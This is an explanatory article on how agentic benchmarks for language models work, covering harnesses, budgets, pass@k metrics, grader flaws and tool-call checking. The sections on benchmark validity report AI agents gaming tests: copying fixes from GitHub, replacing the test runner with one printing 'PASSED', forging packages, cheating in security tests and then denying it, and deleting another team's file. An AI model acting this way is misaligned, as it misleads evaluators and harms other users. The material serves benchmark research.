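# Evaluating language models as agents: the skills inside a task score and the effect of the harness

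## What is tested when a language model acts as an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. For years, most tests of these models resembled school exams. The model wrote one answer to each question, and a program compared it with a key. An agent evaluation gives the model a task and tools for doing it. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe the tools as part of a "multi-turn feedback loop" in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again until it has dealt with a hard problem, such as a bug in a program. An agentic benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, and its main result is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts that complete the task.

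A model cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The software that does this for it is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. The harness also builds the model's prompt, offers it tools, manages how much of the history it can read, handles errors and stops the attempt. An agent is the model and the harness together. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts agents this way, and its corpus of results from 30 benchmarks contains 745 agents, made from 343 models and 221 harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, the software that hands out tasks, records attempts and adds up the grades. Below, "harness" on its own means the agent harness.

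### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a few facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a command or function. For example, a tool call for reading a file names the tool, `shell`, and gives the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the tool call and the command's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which again writes either a message or a tool call.

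The cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. In Codex, a message without a tool call ends it. Benchmarks usually also limit steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or time, and the harness stops any attempt that reaches a limit.

The model only proposes actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that whether a proposed action takes effect depends on the harness, which has to validate it, carry it out and report the result.

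The prompt also grows with every pass, and it must fit, along with the model's output, in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at one step. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, so a long attempt can outgrow the window. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) counts building the prompt, interpreting the model's output, retrying, summarising and stopping as harness decisions, so it treats any single benchmark score as the joint result of those decisions and the model.

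*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a Google model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, and fed the result of each action back to it. For question answering, the model had three actions (search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, finish with an answer) and a limit of five or seven steps. This loop predates the benchmarks that now depend on it. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database and a card game. It sorted the attempts by how they ended: context window exceeded, bad formatting, invalid action, turn limit reached, or complete. SWE-bench, with 2,294 software problems, made repairing real code the standard example of an agent task. A repair counts only if it applies cleanly and all the relevant tests pass. The original SWE-bench paper did not test agents, however, and the harnesses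 now associated with the benchmark came later. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that the original paper described no harness, and that each model wrote one patch from one prompt.

### A bug fix in seven steps

In an invented example of the loop, a user of a small online shop reports that checkout crashes whenever a discount code is worth 0%. The cause is a line in the shop's Python program, in `pricing.py`, that raises an error `if not rate`. The programmer meant to catch a missing discount, but in Python `not rate` is also true when the rate is zero. The agent gets the user's report, a tool for running shell commands, a tool for editing files, and a limit of 30 steps.

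| Step | What the model wrote | What the harness did | Skill involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short plan (find the discount code, reproduce the crash, repair it, test it) and a search of the project for "discount" | Ran the search, found 240 matching lines, passed on the first 100 | Planning, choosing a tool |
| 2 | A request to open `pricing.py`, the likeliest file on the list | Returned the contents of the file | Choosing what to read |
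| 3 | The command `pytest`, to run the project's existing tests | Ran it and passed on the system's error, "command not found" | None: this action failed |
| 4 | The same tests by another route, `python -m pytest` | Returned the report: 11 tests pass, none of them with a zero discount | Recovering from an error |
| 5 | An edit that turns `if not rate` into `if rate is None`, in a tool call with a stray comma | Ignored the comma and made the edit | Repairing the code |
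| 6 | One command that adds a test with a zero discount and runs all the tests | Returned the report: 12 tests pass | Checking its own work |
| 7 | A closing message with no tool call | Ended the attempt | Judging that the job is done |

A trial is one attempt at one task. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results, shown here as the seven rows. A grader then checks whether the agent did the task. The grader here is a pair of tests hidden from the agent, one with a zero discount and one with no discount. Both pass, so the trial counts as a success. The last column lists sub-skills, which are parts of task performance that can be described separately, such as choosing a tool, planning or recovering from an error.

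The harness was responsible for several of the events that decided this trial. It showed 100 of the 240 search results, and if `pricing.py` had first appeared on line 150, the model would have had to search again. It also passed on the full error text in step 3. If it had returned only "command failed", the model would have had to guess what went wrong, and the recovery in step 4 would have been harder even though the model's skill at recovering from errors was the same. The harness's handling of the comma mattered too. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which a strict harness treats a slightly malformed tool call as a failure and a lenient one repairs it and continues, so the same model output can fail in one trial and succeed in another.

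The step limit also affects the result. With a limit of four steps, the trial fails, even though the model has already read the faulty line. With a limit of five, it passes, because the model has repaired the file by then and the grader inspects only the file. The check in step 6 therefore doesn't affect the score. The trial would get the same score if the model had typed the right test command the first time, or if it had guessed the repair and never run a test.

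The exam version of this task would print the function and ask which line causes the crash, with a line number as the key. Guo and colleagues characterise such static tests by their fixed input, single evaluation of the output, and surroundings that do not change in response to the model. This kind of exam isolates the diagnosis, so a wrong answer has few possible causes besides a wrong diagnosis. The agentic version also tests the diagnosis, but the result depends on the other steps in the task. A model that could have named the line at once may never find the file, while one whose first idea is wrong may correct it after reading a test report. Early mistakes also carry forward, since each step starts from the files as the previous steps left them. The agentic test is closer to the work itself, but a failure has many possible causes.

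### What goes into a score

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two published pass rates on a subset of SWE-bench, for nominally the same model, that differed by about ten percentage points. They spent an afternoon on the two reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which number to cite. The two results came from different harnesses, and the official harness had changed version in the meantime.

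An agentic score depends on the model, the harness, the environment, the grader and the budget.

The environment is whatever the agent's actions affect, such as files, websites, programs and sometimes a simulated person. It needs a boundary, which *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build models of the El Niño climate cycle, sets by running each attempt in its own container, a sealed-off software environment built from the same template. The graders and held-out observations are kept outside the container, where the agent cannot read them.

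A grader may be a test, a script, another model or a person, and what it checks matters as much as which kind it is. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, so a grader that reads only the closing message can be wrong.

The budget covers steps, tokens, time and money. The harness usually enforces it, but the same harness can run with very different limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same simple harness and raised the token budget well beyond the usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per trial added 11.7 points on average, with a spread of ±11.0. On Humanity's Last Exam,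 a set of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The gains on two software benchmarks were much smaller, at 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, and these were raised less than twofold, compared with tenfold or more on the other two benchmarks, so the results don't show that budget is unimportant for software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the new limit. The models could also submit repeated answers, and in half of the trials they learned whether each answer was right, which an ordinary benchmark would not allow. The size of the gains is therefore specific to that protocol. It seems safer to conclude that a low score may only mean the model ran out of budget.

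Comparing scores requires a few more terms. A configuration is one model in one harness with fixed settings, including the budget. A run is one pass of a configuration through a whole task set, with one trial per task. A rerun repeats a run with the same configuration and task set. Reruns rarely give identical scores, because models pick their words partly at random. A harness swap compares the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses.

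Suppose switching from harness X to harness Y raises one model's score from 50% to 60%. A second model scores 55% in X. If Y added ten points to every model's score, the second model would reach 65%. If it reaches only 58%, the seven-point difference is a model-harness interaction, the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing and can't be explained by adding a model effect and a harness effect. When interactions are large, which model is better depends on the harness.

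### One attempt or several

Since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, evaluators often run several trials per task. They can then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time.

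If an agent solves a task 70% of the time and k is 3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 1 − 0.027, or 97.3%. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%. When k is 1, both measures equal the pass rate with one trial per task.

In practice nobody knows the 70%. An evaluator runs n trials of a task, sees c successes, and asks what would happen on drawing k of those n trials at random. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b items out of a, the estimates are:

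- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With seven successes in ten trials and k = 3, the two formulas give 99.2% and 29.2%. These differ from the 97.3% and 34.3% above because ten trials are a small sample. Averaged over many such samples from a task with a true success rate of 70%, the results would approach those values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier trials must leave nothing behind for later ones. If the shop's repaired `pricing.py` were still in place when the second trial began, that trial would provide no useful evidence.

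Both measures are averaged over a benchmark's tasks, and unlike pass@1, they depend on how an agent's successes are spread across those tasks. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1, pass^3 and pass@3 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half of the time has the same pass@1, but a pass^3 of 12.5% and a pass@3 of 87.5%. Real agents fall between these extremes. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been around 2%, so many of its successes must have come from tasks that it solved nearly every time.

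Newer models differ a great deal in how reliably they repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), the highest share of any model, but only 17.60% in all 20 trials (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1, the single-trial success rate, at 58.31%, but second by pass^20, at 46.89%, less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.

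## What agentic benchmarks ask for and how they grade it

Most widely used agentic benchmarks draw their tasks from six kinds of work. The last column of the table lists the sub-skills a model seems to need to pass each kind of task without cheating.

| Work | Benchmarks | Task | Environment | Grader | Sub-skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro | Fix a reported bug or add a feature | A copy of a real project's code | Hidden tests | Searching code, diagnosis, editing |
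| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench | Compile a program, train a model, configure a system | A container with a terminal | Tests on the finished system | Planning, choosing commands, recovering from errors |
| Customer service | τ-bench, τ²-bench, τ³-bench | Handle a customer's request under company rules | Company records and a simulated customer | Final state of the records, required text in replies | Asking questions, following rules, refusing |
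| General assistance | GAIA, Gaia2 | Answer a research question, or carry out errands in simulated apps | Web and files, or a simulated phone | Match with a short answer, or a check of the changes made | Searching, reading, combining facts |
| Computer use | OSWorld | Operate ordinary desktop programs | A virtual computer | Script that inspects the final state | Reading a screen, clicking accurately |
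| Professional work | GDPval | Produce a document such as a report or spreadsheet | Files that come with the assignment | Expert reviewers | Knowledge of the field, judgement, presentation |

### The tasks

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group pass before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else.

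The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, and later models have scored well above that. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 without internet access in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The model passed 422 of the 447 easier problems and, in its first run on them, 36 of the 45 hardest, for 93% overall.

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks. Its public set contains 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Each task comes with a written specification, and the repairs often span several files. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

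Dan and colleagues then removed some tasks and repaired others to make V2, which has 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of them, GPT-6 Astra in Codex 96.9%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a harness with a single shell tool, 87.2%. On a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, the same three systems score 98.0%, 90.2% and 52.9%. Dan and colleagues chose that subset from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, so some of the wider spread comes from the selection. Each task in the subset also accounts for about two percentage points of the score.

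Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-written tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution that shows the task is possible. The benchmark comes with its own harness, Terminus 2, which sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal that stays open throughout the trial. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus 2 passed 21 of 36 tasks, or 58.3%. That figure is a poor guide to the current best, because a single task changes it by almost three points and stronger models have since come out.

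The tasks are long enough that failed commands and missing packages are routine, so recovering from errors is a larger part of the work than in a short repair. *TerminalWorld* (2026) objects that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work. If so, a high score may not predict competence at routine jobs.

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the agent works for an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer and reveals the request over several messages. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the records and apply a written policy, which sometimes means refusing the request. A successor, τ²-bench, also gives the simulated customer tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair that it cannot make itself.

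Each GAIA question has a short, definite answer, such as a name or a number, but finding it may take several searches and a few files. Gaia2 tasks take place in simulated phone apps, where messages and events arrive while the agent is working. Agents in OSWorld operate a virtual computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so a model can identify the right setting to change and still fail by clicking in the wrong place.

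GDPval covers documents that people in many occupations produce for work. OpenAI says that experts in each field write the tasks privately and that trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. By contrast, Liu and Han describe Sun and colleagues' Agents' Last Exam (2026) as a benchmark designed to rank whole systems rather than models alone.

### What a pass means under different graders

τ-bench compares the database after a conversation with the database as it should be, so an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Suppose a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket and the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that looks up the booking, explains the rule and declines will pass, but so will one that sends an empty message. A person reading both conversations would accept only the first.

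*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that always returns nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The baseline for these tasks is therefore 38% rather than zero, and an agent can score below it by making changes it should have refused to make. This doesn't make real agents' scores 38 points too high, because an agent that refuses for the right reason has earned its pass.

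Final-state grading works well when a task has a definite end state and the route to it doesn't matter, but whoever writes the grader has to anticipate every acceptable end state. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues also calls for checks on parts of the environment that shouldn't change. Without these checks, an agent that books the right flight but cancels another passenger's could still pass.

Hidden tests check how a program behaves, so many different programs can pass them, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. In the SWE-bench family, the tests come from the project's own history. Developers wrote them to check one particular repair, so some depend on details of that repair that aren't in the bug report.

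Answer matching, as in GAIA, takes few resources and always gives the same answer the same grade. It can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and it gives credit for lucky guesses.

A rubric breaks a piece of work into criteria, which a person or a model marks one by one. This allows partial credit, but a financial report that meets nine of ten criteria may score 90% and still be useless because the tenth required the correct total. A model grader can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply wherever the expected answer was "N/A".

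In expert preference grading, reviewers compare the agent's work with another version, usually a professional's, and choose the better one. A win rate of 50% means they prefer the agent's version half of the time. It doesn't measure how much of the agent's work is good enough to use, because the agent's version can lose when both are excellent or win when both contain a serious mistake. A GDPval win rate therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a Terminal-Bench pass rate, even though both are percentages.

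### Checking the benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem to two conditions. A task is valid if and only if completing it requires the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and having that ability is enough to complete it. An outcome check is valid if the grader accepts the result if and only if the agent has completed the task. The airline tasks that the silent agent passes fail the first condition, because it passes them without being able to read a ticket rule.

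Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into concrete questions. For example, does the evaluator clear out leftovers from the previous task? Can the agent reach the answers? Has someone verified the tests? Can an agent pass by listing every possible answer? They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in the outcome check, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then measured how much particular flaws could change a score.

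| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | A perfect score with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
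| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A delay command counts as an attack even if it never runs | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores surplus text, and the model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are what a useless or malicious agent could get, and they don't show that any published score is wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are direct evidence of wrong scores. The first comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had already produced, and the second from the results of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent. A benchmark can also decay without anyone editing it. In OSWorld, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, because the grading scripts looked for page elements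 that were no longer there.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to fix CVE-Bench while it was still in development. One of its graders recorded a successful attack whenever anything contacted a certain server. Agents passed suspiciously often because they could contact the server directly from their own network instead of making the target website do it. Blocking that direct access lowered their success rates by 10 points.

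### Correct work that fails

OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified rests partly on an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% (82 problems) had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for models. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

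In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only particular ways of writing the fix. One task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, take account of type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests examine the diagrams. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one problem describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover all three bugs that the original fix dealt with.

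OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July it withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too. A review by AI agents under human supervision had found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by software engineers had found 249. OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in open-source projects, where bug reports and tests come out of long conversations between people who can ask each other what they meant. The benchmark includes only part of those conversations.

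Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) to make V2, the repaired version. The share of tasks that were broken is smaller. For 223 tasks they changed only grading files, for instance to run the tests for one part of a project instead of the whole project, and such a change doesn't imply that the old grade was usually wrong. Of the 480 tasks, 247 had faults in the grading setup or container, 141 had requirements that the instructions never stated, 34 had inadequate tests, 22 gave away part of the solution, 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests, and 21 fell into none of these groups.

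One task from vuls, a security scanner, shows how a capable agent could fail. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, it was instructed to use the name of the application's folder. Two configurations did so and returned `Sample.app`. The hidden test accepted only `Sample`, because the original programmers had removed the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instructions. After Dan and colleagues added this requirement, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no configuration had solved before.

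Repairs of this kind could make a task easier as well as fairer, since every added sentence gives the agent information. To limit this, Dan and colleagues let engineers state what the program must do, but not how the original solution did it, and the engineers never changed a test to fit an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then had to use the new text alone to write a program that passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the new instructions are sufficient, but it can't show that the task is exactly as hard as it was meant to be.

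### Passing without the skill

Weak tests pass incomplete work. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from computing them again. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything and always reports that it found nothing would pass. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests because they chose not to write new ones.

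An agent may also pass because the answer was in the model's training data. SWE-bench draws its tasks from popular public projects, and the original repairs are public too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, wrote out the task's description and the complete repair.

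A model's ability to recall a solution when questioned doesn't prove that it relied on memory during a test, but in one case the model's reasoning during the test was visible. A problem from the web framework Django can be solved only by adding an option called `edit_only`, but the problem description doesn't include this requirement. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the observation that the option might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and the model solved the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

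The more recent result from Liu and Han supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 problems are flawed, and Liu and Han left out at most eight of these. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 34 of the problems they kept, so it must have passed at least 40 flawed ones. It had no internet access, so it could not have looked up the solutions. Memory of the solutions would explain many of these passes. A model might also guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and OpenAI may have judged some problems too harshly. Under any of these explanations, a rise from 85% to 93% on this benchmark is weak evidence of better programming.

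SWE-Bench Pro seems less affected by memorisation. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. V2 doesn't remove the problem, because its tasks still come from public projects and the repairs are older than the models.

An agent with web access can look up a published repair instead of remembering it. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the repair from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model itself.

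The 71% is the share of trials that included a download, and some of those agents could have written the repair themselves. Dan and colleagues report that, while they were preparing V2, one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of the passes depended on the copying.

How often agents look for the answer varies widely. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 trials on V2, or 5%. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Hamin and Edelman identified three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution it had found online, one for o3, and none for the other models. The models, tasks and instructions all differ between these studies, so the 71% is not a general rate for coding agents. But it is high enough to cast doubt on any repair score if the evaluator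 left the web open and didn't read the trajectories.

When an agent looks up a repair, the trial no longer tests whether it can write one. Looking it up isn't necessarily misconduct, though, because a programmer who finds the repair in a newer version of the software would usually be right to use it.

Other shortcuts are harder to excuse. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same container where the agent had been working. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could replace the Python program there with one that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any code. Some real agents did something milder, forging software packages they could not download. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks. V2 copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh container and runs the tests there, where all the trials with forged packages failed.

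The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It counted any attempt to reach the goal by leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules, such as searching for existing answers or attacking systems that were not the target. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% of trials for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated or tried to in 67 of 475. The institute's staff check trajectories so that cheating doesn't count towards its published results.

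In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, which no sensible user would have wanted.

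The rate for any single model is very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the list mean little, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too wide to be due to chance. Subtracting these rates from a benchmark score would be a mistake, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to see whether agents would cheat, and an ordinary task may offer fewer openings. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the models tested, still solved 94.9% of V2 under the strict protocol, where forged packages earned no credit.

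A safer way to estimate the effect on a benchmark is to plant shortcuts in the benchmark's own tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does with Terminal-Bench. A program can detect when an agent uses one, so the count doesn't depend on a person or model guessing from the trajectory. The tasks also test whether a warning in the prompt prevents cheating, including through shortcuts the warning doesn't mention.

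## Testing tool use and planning separately

When an agent fails a long task, the pass rate doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong number or had a bad plan from the start. Several benchmarks try to separate these causes by testing one skill at a time, on tasks so small that little else can go wrong. This works fairly well for tool calls, because a program can usually check whether a call is correct, but less well for planning, partly because researchers use "planning" to mean quite different things.

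### The decisions behind a tool call

A model with tools has to determine whether a task needs one, which one to use, and what arguments to pass (the values that go into the call, such as a date or a file name). If the task needs several calls, the model has to put them in a workable order. It then has to interpret the results.

Models get some of these decisions wrong far more often than others. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) sorted the errors of three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the standard test of tool calls. In one set of 240 requests, none of the available tools fitted, so the right response was to call nothing. The three models called a tool anyway 17, 11 and 6 times. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas. On 200 requests that needed several calls,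 at most 2% of a model's outputs could not be parsed as a list of calls. Between 5.5% and 36% of outputs, depending on the model, had the wrong number of calls. Another 7% to 10% had the right number but a wrong function name or, more often, a wrong argument value.

Longer chains of calls show a similar pattern. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) logged every call, result and variable, and found that models almost never called a function that didn't exist. They had more trouble keeping track of which values earlier calls had produced.

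To test one decision, an evaluator can supply the right answers to all the earlier ones. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) gives the model a finished plan and has it identify the steps that need a tool. In a separate test, the model gets the plan and a list of tools, including some distractors, and has to choose from the list. In the test of arguments, the model also gets the names of the right tools and only has to fill in the values, so a model that always picks the wrong tool can still get full marks on this test. *WTU-EVAL* (2024) tests whether a model can tell when a tool is necessary, using a mix of tasks that need one and tasks the model can answer from its own knowledge.

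The alternative is to have the model do the whole task and classify the failures afterwards. *PluginEval* (2026) counts a request that needs tools as successful only if the model calls every required tool with every argument correct. It assigns each failed request to exactly one category, such as a missed tool, a parameter error or an unnecessary call. The resulting table is easy to read, but it can hide errors that occur together. If a model omits one required tool and passes the wrong date to another, the table counts only one error.

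### How BFCL checks a call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, introduced a way to check function calls without running them. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured list of the function name, parameter names and values, and compares these with a reference. Two calls that list the same named arguments in a different order count as the same call, whereas a plain text comparison would treat them as different. Because nothing has to run, the method works for thousands of functions.

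BFCL has also checked some calls by executing them. This method accepts any call that works, however the model wrote it, but it depends on the service being called. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that BFCL's tests of live web services were brittle because services became unavailable or limited the number of calls.

Tasks with several turns need different checks. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a tool that runs the benchmark, describes two. After each turn, the first check compares the state of the simulated system, such as its files or user records, with the expected state. The second covers actions that change nothing, such as looking up a stock price. It checks that the model's calls include a minimum necessary sequence and allows extra calls, so an agent can list the contents of a folder three times without losing credit. A turn ends when the model makes no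 valid call, and a model that takes more than 20 steps in one turn fails.

A worked example shows how much the choice of check matters. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) illustrates BFCL with a tool that calculates compound interest. Suppose the user has $2,000 in an account that pays 4% a year and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. The tool's description calls for the rate as a decimal fraction. The model writes:

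`calculate_compound_interest(principal=2000, annual_rate=4, years=5)`

The syntax is valid and every argument is a number, as the tool requires, but the rate should be 0.04. With a rate of 4, the money grows fivefold each year, and the tool returns $6,250,000 instead of the correct answer of about $2,433.

| Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Can a program parse the call? | No |
| Do the parameter names and types fit the tool's description? | No, because 4 is a number |
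| Is a tool appropriate for this request? | No, because it is |
| Do the parsed values match the reference? | Yes, 4 does not match 0.04 |
| Does the call run? | No, it runs without an error |
| Does the output match the expected output? | Yes |
| Is the final state of the system right? | No, because the calculation changes nothing |
| Did the model make the necessary calls? | Only if the check covers arguments or results as well as names |

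"Checking by execution" can therefore mean verifying that a call runs correctly, as EvalScope describes it, or verifying that the output is correct, as the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it. Only the output check catches the wrong rate. The state check misses the error here, but would catch it if the call had opened a savings account at 400% interest, because the bank's records would then contain the wrong rate.

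None of the single-call checks tests the last decision, how to interpret the result, because the model never receives the result in a single-turn test. A competent model that received $6,250,000 would detect that something had gone wrong and call the tool again.

### When the checker is wrong

Comparing a tool call with a reference always gives the same verdict on the same call, which *Notation Matters* (2026) counts as an advantage over using a language model as the judge. But the verdict can still be consistently wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists valid calls with nested arguments that BFCL's comparison rejected. Some benchmarks are less strict. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test built from conversations, uses a similarity measure for text values and exact matching for everything else. This helps with harmless differences in wording but not with wrong references, several of which *Switchcraft* corrected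 in the CONFETTI data.

State comparison can also give wrong verdicts. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review the complete records of 200 BFCL tasks attempted by one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 40. In a closer look at 50 multi-turn tasks, the benchmark had failed the model on 25, and 20 of those failures came from a mismatch in state. Some were real failures in which the model had left out a required action. Others came from a difference in punctuation, from fields unrelated to the request, or from the test stopping before the model could correct itself.

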